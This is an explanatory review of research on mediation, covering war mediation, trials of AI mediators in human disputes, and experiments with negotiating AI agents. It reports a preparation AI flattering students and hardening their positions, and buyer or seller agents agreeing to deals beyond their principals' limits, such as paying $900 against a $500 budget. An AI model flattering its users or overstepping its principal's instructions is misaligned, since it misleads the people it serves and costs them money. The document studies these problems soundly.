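Mediated disputes between states are less likely to end in a peace treaty than disputes that the parties negotiate alone, and their treaties fail more often. But skilled mediators go to the most intractable conflicts, so their raw success rates understate how much they help. Lindgren, Wallensteen and Grusell, in *Meeting the New Challenges to International Mediation*, report that a speaker compared this to medicine, where more people die in a hospital than in a student health centre even though the hospital is no worse at curing disease. Svensson and Lundgren (2015), in *Patterns of Peacemaking*, conclude that mediation makes a short-term peaceful settlement more likely.

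Selection can also work in the other direction. Svensson reports in *Luxory of Choice*, which describes a project about where mediators go, that parties in civil wars accept mediation only in the most damaging conflicts, but that the same is not true of disputes between states. In the Western Hemisphere data, Crescenzi and colleagues found signs that states turned to mediation when it was most likely to succeed. A raw success rate could therefore understate how well mediation works in civil wars and overstate how well it works in border disputes.

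This can distort comparisons between insiders, who are mediators from the society in conflict, and outsiders. Insiders are much more common in less intense conflicts, and outsiders get the harder ones. After adjusting for this difference, Svensson still found that insiders made a negotiated settlement more likely. As in the Maryland court studies, the adjustment may have missed something, such as a mediator learning in a private phone call that both sides were ready to stop.

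Biased and neutral mediators are also hard to compare because the parties help to choose the mediator. Svensson argues that a side looks for a mediator who favours it when it expects to make large concessions. If so, some treaties have strong protections because the parties were already heading for a far-reaching deal, which is also part of why they chose a biased mediator. Rebel strength may also matter. Clayton, in *Relative rebel strength and the onset and outcome of civil war mediation*, argues that stronger rebels make both mediation and a settlement more likely, because the government fears for its survival.

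The data also leave out mediators whom nobody would accept. *Biased Mediation* presents a theory in which parties agree to a biased mediator only if the bias is not too great. If this is right, a finding that biased mediators do well would apply to moderately biased ones, and would not be evidence that a party's closest ally should mediate.

The choice of mediator also depends on who volunteers. States with historical links to the parties are more likely to offer, and Beber argues that the mediators most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to step in. Suppose impartial mediators would settle 50% of a group of wars and biased mediators 30%, but biased mediators take on 80 of every 100. The observed success rate would be 34%, well below the 50% that impartial mediators could achieve. The parties' demand for mediators may not correct this. *Who Mediates?*, a study of international mediation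 from 1950 to 1990, found no support for the claim that more effective mediators receive more mandates, and found that neutrality also mattered less than other factors.

Researchers cannot randomly assign mediators to wars. The closest Svensson's project came was an experiment in Ethiopia, in which he and Karen Brounéus randomly chose participants for a dialogue programme from pools of interested people. The participants were not negotiating an end to a war.

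### Mediators with ties to both sides

Almost half of civil war mediations between 1989 and 2005 involved more than one mediator, so it is often too simple to ask whether "the mediator" was biased. Menninga measured how far the biases in each team balanced out. Teams with ties to both the government and the rebels were more likely to produce an agreement than unbalanced teams, but only when the team was small. Balance also affected whether the agreement stopped the violence, though not in the way Menninga expected.

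Her explanation is that each side has a mediator it trusts to protect its interests in the talks and to help if the other side breaks the agreement. A mediator with no ties to either side can offer less protection and less help. The negotiations in Angola had some of this balance. The United States and Russia, which had backed opposite sides during the Cold War, worked with Portugal and the United Nations to broker the Lusaka Protocol of 1994. Full-scale war returned four years later, which shows why reaching an agreement is an incomplete measure of success.

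*Leanings and Dealings*, which covers every civil war mediation by international organisations from 1975 to 2004, reports a similar result. Organisations whose member states supported both sides did better than those whose members were disinterested. Both kinds could score near zero on a measure of relative bias, so this finding suggests that some of the dispute about "neutral" mediators comes from treating balance and indifference as the same thing. Lee (2013), in *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*, also found that success depended on the sum of a mediator's impartiality and interest, not on the level of either alone.

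Adding mediators can do harm. In Burundi, mediators who failed to coordinate sent the parties different signals and undermined the peace process. *Disaggregating Mediations* argues that effectiveness first rises and then falls as a team grows, and that mediators with a history of conflict with one another do worse. This is a problem for balanced teams, because the allies of two enemies are often rivals themselves. In *Multiparty mediation in civil war*, Menninga found that the number and the diversity of mediators had opposite effects on success. She had expected diversity to help and numbers to hurt, which would favour a small, diverse team.

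A neutral mediator can help create such a team. In the late 1980s Sweden mediated between the United States, which supported Israel, and the Palestine Liberation Organization. Svensson credits this with helping turn the United States from a supporter of one side into a peacemaker.

### From allies to vendors

Much of what makes states effective mediators has no counterpart in a $1,000 dispute over customer records. Lindgren and colleagues cite data in which military threats featured in 85% of mediations. *Committing to Bargain*, a study of civil wars from 1945 to 1999, found that parties were more likely to negotiate and to reach deals when the mediator was able and willing to enforce good-faith bargaining. Mediators in commercial disputes can't send peacekeepers, so the findings on security guarantees and power sharing are of little use for predicting how AI agents will settle. A marketplace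 that can suspend a trader's account does have some leverage, though.

The advantage of access to one side's information applies more easily to AI mediation. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels argue in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* that mediators who know the combatants well are more effective, because combatants have reasons to misrepresent information. The company that sells the supplier its AI agent might run a mediator with access to that agent's logs. This mediator could check whether the customer records were already corrupt when they arrived, while an independent mediator would have to ask the supplier.

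A mediator in a commercial dispute can also have the power to bind one side. In the earlier example, no deal was possible because the buyer doubted that a supplier short of cash would pay in a month. Suppose the mediator belongs to the marketplace where the supplier sells, and can deduct the refund from the supplier's future sales. If that raises the chance of payment from 80% to 95%, a promise of $527 is worth just over the buyer's minimum of $500, and the two sides can settle anywhere between $527 and $600. The mediator helps because it has a hold over the supplier's money. Merely sympathising with the supplier would not make the promise any safer.

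Svensson's finding about governments and rebels suggests a different arrangement, in which the supplier reassures the buyer by accepting a mediator tied to the buyer. This arrangement is less convincing for a commercial dispute. Unless that mediator can do something about a missed payment, the supplier risks little by accepting it, so its acceptance gives the buyer little reason for confidence.

If a vendor loses nothing when its customer goes to arbitration, its mediator might also try to look loyal by encouraging the customer's agent to hold out. Making the vendor pay part of the arbitration fee would reduce this temptation, just as sharing the losses from war does for the mediator in Rauchhaus's model.

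The equivalent of a balanced team would be two mediators, one from each side's vendor. Each could inspect its own side's records, exchange evidence with the other, and then tell its own agent how strong the opposing case was. Each agent would hear bad news from a source with no obvious reason to favour its opponent. But the vendors may be competitors, and the research on rival states suggests that they could then work together badly. A marketplace that both sides use could also mediate. Like the insiders in Svensson's research, it has information that outsiders lack and must keep dealing with the parties afterwards.

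A marketplace could avoid the selection problem that makes the war data hard to interpret, but only if it assigned both disputes and mediators at random. If vendors could decline cases, they might take the easy ones and leave the rest to a neutral mediator, which would make that mediator look less effective than it is.

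## Trials of AI mediators between people

Researchers have run several controlled trials of AI mediators between people. The strength of the evidence from each trial depends on what the AI was compared with. McLaughlin (2026), in *AI and Mediation*, reviewed the evidence up to March and found no study that compared an AI with a trained professional mediator on any task. The humans in the comparisons were untrained volunteers or law students.

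Neither of the two most cited early studies tested an AI mediator on people in a dispute with each other. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind tested on 5,734 people in the UK, takes a group's opinions on a public question and drafts a statement for everyone to endorse. By McLaughlin's figures, unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, and participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human volunteers 56% of the time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the groups ended up less divided, although the revised statements gave minority views too much weight. The participants had no claims against each other. *Robots in the Middle* (2024) used 50 written disputes. Raters who did not know whether a human or a model had written each response judged the models' choice of intervention at least as good as a human's in 62% of cases, and their messages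 at least as good in 84%. The humans in this comparison were annotators, and no disputants replied to the messages.

### A refund dispute with an AI, a novice or nobody

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* tested mediators in live refund disputes between human sellers and an AI buyer, and included a group without a mediator. Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people online to play the seller. In the story, the buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the wrong one had arrived, while the seller believed the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. They could bargain over the refund, the two reviews and apologies. Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered, and could earn a bonus for getting what mattered most. If either side walked away, neither the seller nor a human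 mediator got a bonus.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, played every buyer. The AI mediator consisted of two newer OpenAI models. The smaller one read each message and rated the need to step in from one to ten. If the score was above seven, the larger one wrote to the parties. The human mediators were novices from the same online pool as the sellers and were given almost the same instructions as the AI.

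| | AI mediator | No mediator | Novice human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
| Ended in impasse | 47.3% | 54.2% | 58.0% |
| Seller's negative emotion (0 to 1), before and after the mediator's messages | Fell from 0.24 to 0.18 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Seller's positive emotion (0 to 1), before and after | Rose from 0.09 to 0.14 | No significant change | No significant change |
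| Joint gains when the sides' priorities differed most | Higher than with a novice (p = 0.056) | Not in the test | Lower than with the AI |
| Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | – | 7% |

The AI had the lowest impasse rate, but chance could easily produce differences of this size. Its rate was seven percentage points lower than with no mediator, and the data are consistent with anything from about 25 points lower to 11 points higher. If the true difference is seven points, a trial would need around 800 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

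The result on negative emotion is more reliable. Another language model rated the emotion in the seller's messages just before and just after each intervention. For the group without a mediator, Hale and Gratch had the AI mark where it would have intervened and compared the messages on either side, so the fall in anger, fear and sadness was not just due to time passing. But the comparison covers only the next message or so, and the model's ratings matched human ratings moderately well for anger and hardly at all for fear. Positive emotion rose with the AI, but the three groups did not differ significantly, so this does not show that the AI cheered people up more than a novice would.

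Joint gains are possible when the two sides care about different things. If the buyer mainly wants money and the seller mainly wants the bad review removed, a refund in exchange for a retraction serves both. In disputes like this, pairs with the AI mediator scored more combined points than pairs with a novice mediator, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gain was clearer for the human sellers than for the AI buyer, whose result was not significant. The comparison leaves out disputes without a mediator, so it doesn't show whether the AI creates more value than leaving the parties alone.

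The mediators' messages suggest that the difference came from how specific their advice was. For example, the AI proposed that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, and that both sides update their reviews. One of the novices told the parties that both would "have to make some compromises".

Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its 100 points, an advantage that real mediators lack. The experiment therefore tests whether an AI can use private information, but not whether the parties would give it that information truthfully, which is the harder problem in the game theory of mediation.

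The AI buyer also seems to have made the dispute much harder to settle. When people play both sides of the same scenario, about one dispute in five ends in impasse, compared with more than half in this study when there was no mediator. In one dispute that Hale and Gratch print, the buyer walked away after the seller wrote, "I don't negotiate with customers like this." The impasse rate therefore depends partly on how well a mediator can get a language model to settle.

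### What beating a novice is worth

A novice may be no better than no mediator at all, so outperforming one is a very low standard for an AI. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues ran 98 disputes over the same jersey with people on both sides and a novice mediating. The novices stepped in at least once in about 83% of the disputes. The parties settled 81% of those and 77% of the rest, which is not a significant difference. The mediators also rated their own help more highly than the disputants did. In the experiment with the AI buyer, novices had the highest impasse rate of the three groups.

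The same paper includes two results in favour of AI mediators. In one, 106 people each read part of a dispute and compared an intervention by a language model with one by a novice, without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's by 71 to 35. But they were onlookers, and a message they liked might still annoy the person who receives it.

Hale and colleagues also worked out when GPT-4o would have stepped into each of the 98 live disputes. Among the novices whose timing was more like the model's, 11% of disputes ended in impasse, compared with 29% among the others. This is weaker evidence for the model's judgement than it appears, because in a calm dispute the novice and the model may both stay silent, which counts as perfect agreement, and a calm dispute will probably settle anyway. The link between timing and impasse was also not quite statistically significant. A second measure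 partly avoids the problem with calm disputes by comparing the reasons for stepping in, and only in disputes where the novice did so. Novices who acted for the same reasons as the model had significantly fewer impasses.

Comparing AI with no third party is a more demanding test, and AI has not yet been shown to increase agreement in it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three decided by text chat how to divide a real donation among charities. Some groups had an AI facilitator, which guides a discussion much as a mediator does, but these groups had no dispute to settle. Across two studies with 879 participants, facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, although participants preferred it. They said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts and surveys did not show that participation was more equal.

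The facilitators also shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions. Participants' satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether an AI third party is neutral. In the $1,000 dispute over customer records, 5.5% of the fee is $55, which is more than half of the $100 range in which the buyer and the supplier could settle.

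### Improving a deal after the parties have made it

An AI may be more useful once the parties have agreed. In Yang and Nyarko's web-domain experiment, which had 344 participants, GPT-4.1 suggested better terms to some of the pairs after a sale. It interviewed each person in those pairs for three minutes before writing its proposal. The experiment tested post-settlement settlement, a procedure that the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985.

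Both people accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. In nine pairs only one person did, and in one pair neither did. Participants who had been through the AI stage rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 for those who had not. They also thought the agreement was fairer.

The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals. It added terms that the parties had left out, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 16% of these pairs had included anything besides the price in their own deal. A printed checklist of what a domain sale should cover might have produced some of the same benefit, but nobody tested one.

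The group without the AI stage had no interview and no second look at the deal. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that the extra attention, or the description of the offer as a "win-win", may explain part of the rise in satisfaction. The acceptance rate does not depend on a comparison with that group, and people could always keep their old deal, so most of them presumably thought the new terms were at least as good. But nobody measured how much the terms were worth or whether the parties would have carried them out.

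Earlier software did much worse at this. Yang and Nyarko describe a 1997 test in which 14 pairs whose deals could be improved reached the post-settlement stage, and three found a better deal. In a later test of an online system called Inspire, 21 of 163 such pairs did. Those systems calculated new packages from preferences the parties had stated before the talks, but preferences change during a negotiation. The parties also had to start bargaining again, which people disliked. With a language model, the parties can describe what they want now and have the new terms written for them.

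People have good reason to be more open after a deal. Yang and Nyarko give the example of a buyer who needs the domain in time for a product launch. Before the price is agreed, a seller who learns of the deadline can hold out for more. After that, the buyer can fall back on the existing deal, so the seller can no longer use the deadline to raise the price. They also cite an experiment on procurement auctions in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most. Winning suppliers recommended that location 94% of the time after the auction, compared with 42% for bidders asked beforehand.

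The same thing could happen in the $1,000 dispute. Say the two sides have settled on a refund of $550. A corrected file by Friday would still be worth $300 to the buyer, and the supplier could produce one for $100. If both tell the mediator this, it can propose a refund of $350 plus the corrected file. The buyer then gets $650 in value instead of $550, and the supplier's cost falls from $550 to $450. Before the settlement, the buyer would have been unwise to mention the Friday deadline, because the supplier could have used it to press for a smaller refund.

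The parties still have some reason to mislead the mediator. With the corrected file included, any refund between $250 and $450 would be at least as good as the old deal for both sides. If the buyer claims that the file is worth only $150 to it, the range appears to start at $400, and a mediator that splits the difference will propose $425 instead of $350. The existing deal limits how much an honest party can lose, but the parties still have to divide the new gain. Agents that expected a post-settlement stage in every dispute might also hold back useful offers during the first negotiation so they could get something in return for them later.

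None of this is evidence that an AI can break an impasse, because pairs that failed to agree never reached the AI. The 87% covers only pairs that had already made a deal. Their fallback was that signed deal, whose terms both knew. At an impasse, the fallback is arbitration or no deal, each side may keep its view of that fallback secret, and admitting a limit is still risky.

The procedure still looks promising as an addition to a negotiation between agents, because it costs little to run and does not work by calming anyone down. Participants could paste their confidential instructions into the interview, and an agent could do the same. However, the agent could only reveal and trade on interests that its principal had told it about.

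### Preparing the parties, and the problem of flattery

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) used a language model to prepare each party before mediation and, unusually, compared it with professional mediators. Thirty-eight students prepared for a quarrel between roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a human mediator.

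Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by similar amounts in both groups, though the groups were so small that the trial could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. Only the students with a human mediator became significantly more confident as negotiators. The AI was better at working out what the students wanted, with an average error 36% smaller than the human mediators'. Despite its size, the trial is the closest so far to a fair comparison between an AI and a professional mediator.

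The AI agreed with students too much, a habit AI researchers call sycophancy. About 37% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages. On a five-point scale, students rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important after talking to the AI, but 0.36 points less important after talking to a human mediator. Someone who cares more about every issue is harder to satisfy, so preparing with an AI like this one could make a settlement less likely even though it leaves people feeling ready.

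A separate module checked each message before the system sent it, but rejected only 2.6% of them. A single encouraging remark is harmless, so a module that checks one message at a time will miss a steady stream of them. Bergen and Kraus then rewrote the instructions to tell the model to affirm only what would help in the negotiation, challenge vague answers and ask about backup plans. They also made the checking module stricter, and it flagged 22% of messages.

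With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human level. The students' confidence as negotiators rose significantly, but their trust in the mediator did not, perhaps because people like to hear that they are right or because 22 students are too few to show an increase. Bergen and Kraus do not report whether the new version also made the students less attached to their positions, which was the purpose of the change, and nobody in either study went on to negotiate.

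Sycophancy would be a problem for any mediator that meets the sides separately, whether they are people or AI agents. If the mediator tells each agent in the $1,000 dispute that its case is strong, it adds to the overconfidence that can rule out a settlement.

Potential clients also accepted a mediator's use of AI more readily for preparation than during a session in Choi's *Using AI in My Disputes?*, which drew on 12 interviews and a survey of 152 people. According to McLaughlin, the Singapore International Mediation Centre keeps its tool MAIA out of sessions and uses it to draw up chronologies, set out where the parties agree and differ, and draft settlement terms for lawyers to revise.

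### When people know that the helper is an AI

These trials mostly did not test how people react to a mediator they know is an AI. The sellers in the refund dispute were told only at the end that the others in the chat had been AI. Bergen and Kraus instructed their model not to introduce itself as an AI, but to say so if asked. By contrast, users of a commercial AI mediator will usually know that it is an AI.

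*AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* describes an experiment that tested how labeling a facilitator as an AI affects people's opinion of it. Participants read heated online conversations that ended with a message from a facilitator. The wording was identical, but some participants saw it attributed to an AI and others to a human. They rated the supposed AI as less warm and less competent, although machines are often seen as cold but capable. People who had already been exposed to the AI facilitator were much less averse to it.

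The conversations were fictional and the participants were not in them, so we don't know whether disputants would react the same way, and a live version of the experiment is still under way. But a principal who reads the transcript of its agent's mediation is also an onlooker, and may think less of a sensible proposal because an AI made it.

Labelling a mediator as AI seems to matter most when it tries to show understanding. McLaughlin cites research covering nine studies and 6,282 participants, in which AI-written replies made people feel heard, but much less so once they knew a machine had written them. If this holds in mediation, the AI in the refund dispute might have calmed the sellers less had they known it was an AI. The label should matter less for the trade-offs it suggests, because exchanging a refund for a retraction is worth the same whoever proposes it.

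People may also lose faith in an AI's neutrality when it does more than organize the discussion. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) gave 12 university students a scripted disagreement and an AI mediator in their group chat. The students valued the AI as neutral, but questioned its neutrality more as they imagined it guiding or challenging the team. This was only a small design workshop, but it suggests a trade-off. The AI's main advantage over the novices in the refund dispute was its readiness to propose specific terms, which can also make a mediator look biased.

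A machine-like mediator can do better than a human one. In an experiment at Aarhus University in Denmark, 286 people negotiated in pairs over the break-up of a company. Most pairs had not settled after 15 minutes. Some of these pairs then took a five-minute break, while in others each person received 25 minutes of advice. A computer program determined the advice, which people received on a screen, from a human mediator or from a small robot with a simplified human shape. Pairs with the robot reached more agreements than pairs with the human mediator, though not significantly more than pairs with the screen. The robot pairs also reached more agreements that benefited both sides than any other group.

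A hidden person operated the robot and spoke for it, so this was not a trial of AI. The robot's pairs reached more agreements than the human mediator's, but the difference was only just significant on a one-sided test and would have missed the usual threshold on a two-sided one. Participants did not judge the robot's agreements to be fairer. The experimenters suspect that the robot's strangeness prompted people to think more freely, since half of the agreements that went beyond the options in the instructions came from its pairs. That effect would probably fade as people got used to the robot, and it would not occur between software agents.

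### When a machine decides

The evidence is better on how people view machines that impose a decision, as a judge or an arbitrator does. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people see a machine's judgment as less fair than a human's. The gap narrowed when the machine held a hearing or people could understand its reasons. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap among 264 participants, who saw decisions by a human and an AI together much as they saw decisions by a human alone.

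In the largest of these studies, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to evaluate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision was made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Human review closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer barely looked at the case. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

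If a brief human review reassures people as much as a careful one, a company can use it to make a flawed system seem fair without improving the system. Chen and colleagues call this human-washing.

These results do not transfer directly to mediation. People who have to live with a ruling may want to know that a person considered the case, but disputants can review a mediator's proposal themselves and refuse it. They might therefore tolerate an AI mediator more than an AI judge, although the facilitator experiment found that people rated the AI lower even when it was only offering help. A direct test would give disputants the same settlement proposal labelled "AI", "human" or "human-reviewed", and count how many accept.

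When AI agents settle a dispute, ratification brings a person back into the process. But if the principal approves the settlement without reading it, the procedure could look fair to outsiders even though the principal has checked nothing.

### Quarrels and claims outside the laboratory

Most of these trials used invented disputes with a bonus of a few dollars at stake. *SpeakSoftly* (2026) went further and tested AI interventions in couples' arguments by text message, first with 31 people in staged conflicts and then with 14 of them in real ones. The couples could use their normal channels for anything too sensitive or private, which was a sensible safeguard but means the AI probably saw their milder arguments.

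Commercial services may soon provide better data. Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, based on an interview with Dyspute.ai founder Renee Jackson, describes the company's AI mediator. Adri handles small claims such as a withheld deposit or a missing refund. It interviews each party privately, then immediately proposes a settlement instead of waiting for the parties to make offers. They can accept, reject or amend the proposal, or make a counteroffer.

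An early version in 2025 worked without human involvement, and many testers said they would feel more comfortable with a person in the process. The company rebuilt it and now sells it to mediation providers, whose staff can read everything, including the private interviews, and step in when a case stalls. This may reassure people, but a party with something to hide now has to trust the provider's staff as well as the software.

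Each party can also see how the other voted on Adri's proposals, so neither can answer in confidence. A supplier willing to pay $550 in the $1,000 dispute may vote against a proposal for that amount to avoid revealing its willingness to the buyer.

Jackson's pilot programmes were only beginning to produce case data in 2026, and the eventual aim is to show that Adri works at least as well as a human mediator. But a professional may be the wrong comparison for claims of this size. Mediation often costs more than the claim is worth, so most of these disputes now get no mediator, and the same would be true of a $1,000 dispute between two software agents. An AI mediator could be worth using even if it were worse than a professional, as long as the parties did better with it than on their own.

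## Experiments in which the parties are AI agents

A mediator between AI agents is useful only if the agents would otherwise fail to agree or agree on bad terms. Researchers have run more than 200,000 test negotiations in which agents bargained on their own. Experiments that add a third party are much rarer. The most thorough one uses a delegation mediator, which chooses the parties' actions for them instead of helping them talk.

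### Bargaining without a third party

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had five language models trade goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Each agent had a private limit, called a reservation value. The seller posted a price, and the two agents then had up to ten rounds to exchange messages and formal offers. Every model played both roles against every other model and against itself over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. A price within both agents' limits existed for 400 of the items but not for the other 200.

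When a deal was possible, the agents made one about 94% of the time, but they divided the gains unevenly. If a buyer would pay up to $100 and a seller would accept as little as $60, there is $40 to divide, and a price of $70 gives the buyer 75% of it. The table shows each model's average share in the deals it made, and how often it made a deal when one was possible.

| Model | Share of the gain as buyer | Share of the gain as seller | Deals made as buyer | Deals made as seller |
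|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 97% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 86% | 95% |

Sellers usually did better than buyers, which Bergemann and colleagues attribute to sellers naming the first price. The choice of model mattered about as much as the role. OpenAI's o3 took 62% of the gain when buying from DeepSeek-V3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took 12% when buying from o3.

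As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its own minimum, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and ended up with the smallest share and the fewest deals, so conceding quickly did not help it reach agreement. With only five models, though, it is hard to tell which behavior caused the differences in results.

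*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an MIT competition in which entrants designed AI agents that held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. According to MIT Sloan, ruthless agents did not do best, though many entrants had expected them to.

Strong agents also pushed weak ones into deals they should have refused. When no price suited both sides, any deal broke one side's limit. With o3 as the buyer, sellers broke their limits in 5% of such cases on average. GPT-4.1 did so as the seller in 11.5% of them, and o3 never did against a copy of itself. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent bought one for $900. It also reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. On a $550 refund, 2% is $11, more than a tenth of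 the $100 range in which the two sides of the $1,000 dispute could settle.

If agents already make 94% of the possible deals, a mediator could add at most the other 6%. But these sales were probably easier to agree on than a dispute would be. For an item listed on Craigslist at $100, the seller's minimum was between $30 and $45, and the buyer's maximum was between $20 and $105. When a deal was possible, the two limits were about $34 apart on average, which is nearly as much as the seller's minimum. In the $1,000 dispute, they were $100 apart on a minimum of $500. Weaker models do seem to make fewer deals when there is less room between the limits. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 90% of the possible deals when its maximum was in the highest fifth, but only 80% when it was in the second-lowest fifth.

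The agents also knew their limits exactly, whereas an overconfident disputant can misjudge its own.

*PieArena* (2026) compared more than 25,000 negotiations between language models with 167 sessions at an elite business school, and the best models performed at the level of MBA students. A lack of bargaining skill is therefore probably no longer the main obstacle to agreement. The behavior that developers train into an agent may matter more. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models to imitate recorded negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but lowered the number of deals. A second stage of training, which rewarded good results, brought the number of deals back up but reduced the models' share somewhat. A mediator would therefore have more to do when developers have trained the agents to hold out for a larger share.

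### Six models and four social dilemmas

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested a delegation mediator in social dilemmas, which are games where selfish play pays each player individually but leaves everyone worse off. They used four:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from two to five. If the numbers differ, both players get the lower one, plus two points for whoever named it and minus two for the other.
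- In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to entrust more money to a second player, who decides whether to share the proceeds.
- In the Public Goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning switched on and one without. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points. Each match-up ran three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

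The models played each game once with no additions, and also under several other arrangements. With repetition, they faced the same partner each round, with an 80% chance of another round each time. With reputation, they faced new partners who could see their record. With the mediator, they could let it move for them. With contracts, they could agree on payments to one another that depended on what each did.

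The table shows average scores, adjusted so that 0 is what players get when everyone defects and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates. A score can fall below 0 if others exploit a player, and exceed 1 if a player gains at someone else's expense.

| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Delegation mediator | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
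| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | **0.07** | **0.59** | **0.70** | **0.80** |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and its partners took advantage of this. It also had the lowest score in every other column. Claude did well with the mediator but much less well with contracts, where Tewolde and colleagues found that it was sometimes "overly nice".

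The averages don't show how much the results differed between games. The mediator beat repetition in three of the four games, but not in the Trust Game. Almost all of the contracts' lead over the mediator came from the Public Goods game, where contracts scored 0.88 and the mediator 0.47. In each of the other three games, their scores were within 0.05 of each other. One likely reason for the larger gap is that the Public Goods game has three players, and full delegation becomes less likely with each extra player. If each player independently delegates 80% of the time, two players will both delegate 64% of the time, but three will all delegate only 51% of the time.

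Reputation worked worst. The average was 0.32 when players saw only their partner's own record, and 0.23 when they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. In online marketplaces, most traders are strangers and ratings are the usual safeguard. If agents use ratings poorly, a third party is more useful.

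Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. The average rose to 1.00 with the mediator and to at least 0.99 with either repetition or contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. Competition between agents therefore increased cooperation when a suitable mechanism was in place, mostly by driving out the models that used it badly.

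### Why delegating is never worse

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the mediator changes the players' incentives. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each.

Now suppose each player can also delegate to a mediator with a published rule. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on that player's behalf. The table shows your payoff for each combination of choices.

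| Your choice | The other player cooperates | The other player defects | The other player delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating earns you at least as many points as either of the other choices, whatever the other player does. It earns one point more than defecting if the other player also delegates, and the same otherwise. If there is a 10% chance that the other player will delegate, delegating earns 0.1 points more than defecting on average.

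The threat to defect for a lone delegator is essential. If the mediator cooperated for anyone who delegated, a lone delegator would get 0 points against a defector, who would get 3, and defecting would again be the best choice in every case. As in the game theory of war, the mediator is useful only if it is bound to its rule.

The rule doesn't guarantee cooperation. If you are certain that the other player will defect, you get 1 point whether you delegate or defect, so you have no reason to prefer delegating. Two players who expect each other to defect can therefore keep defecting.

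In the experiment, the average score in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 1.10 points with no mechanism to 1.83 with the mediator. Claude averaged 2.08, slightly more than full cooperation would have given it, which is possible because a delegator gets 3 points when its partner cooperates without delegating. GPT-4o averaged only 1.31. In some cases it identified the best choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

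A contract can give players in the same game a stronger reason to cooperate. Suppose they agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1. Unlike a delegator, a player who has signed this contract doesn't have to rely on the other making the same choice. This may be why the weaker models coped better with contracts.

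### How the agents chose their mediators

The agents designed the mediators themselves, each specifying what its mediator would do for every possible set of delegators. They then voted, approving as many proposals as they liked, and the proposal with the most approvals took effect. Finally, each agent decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or play for itself.

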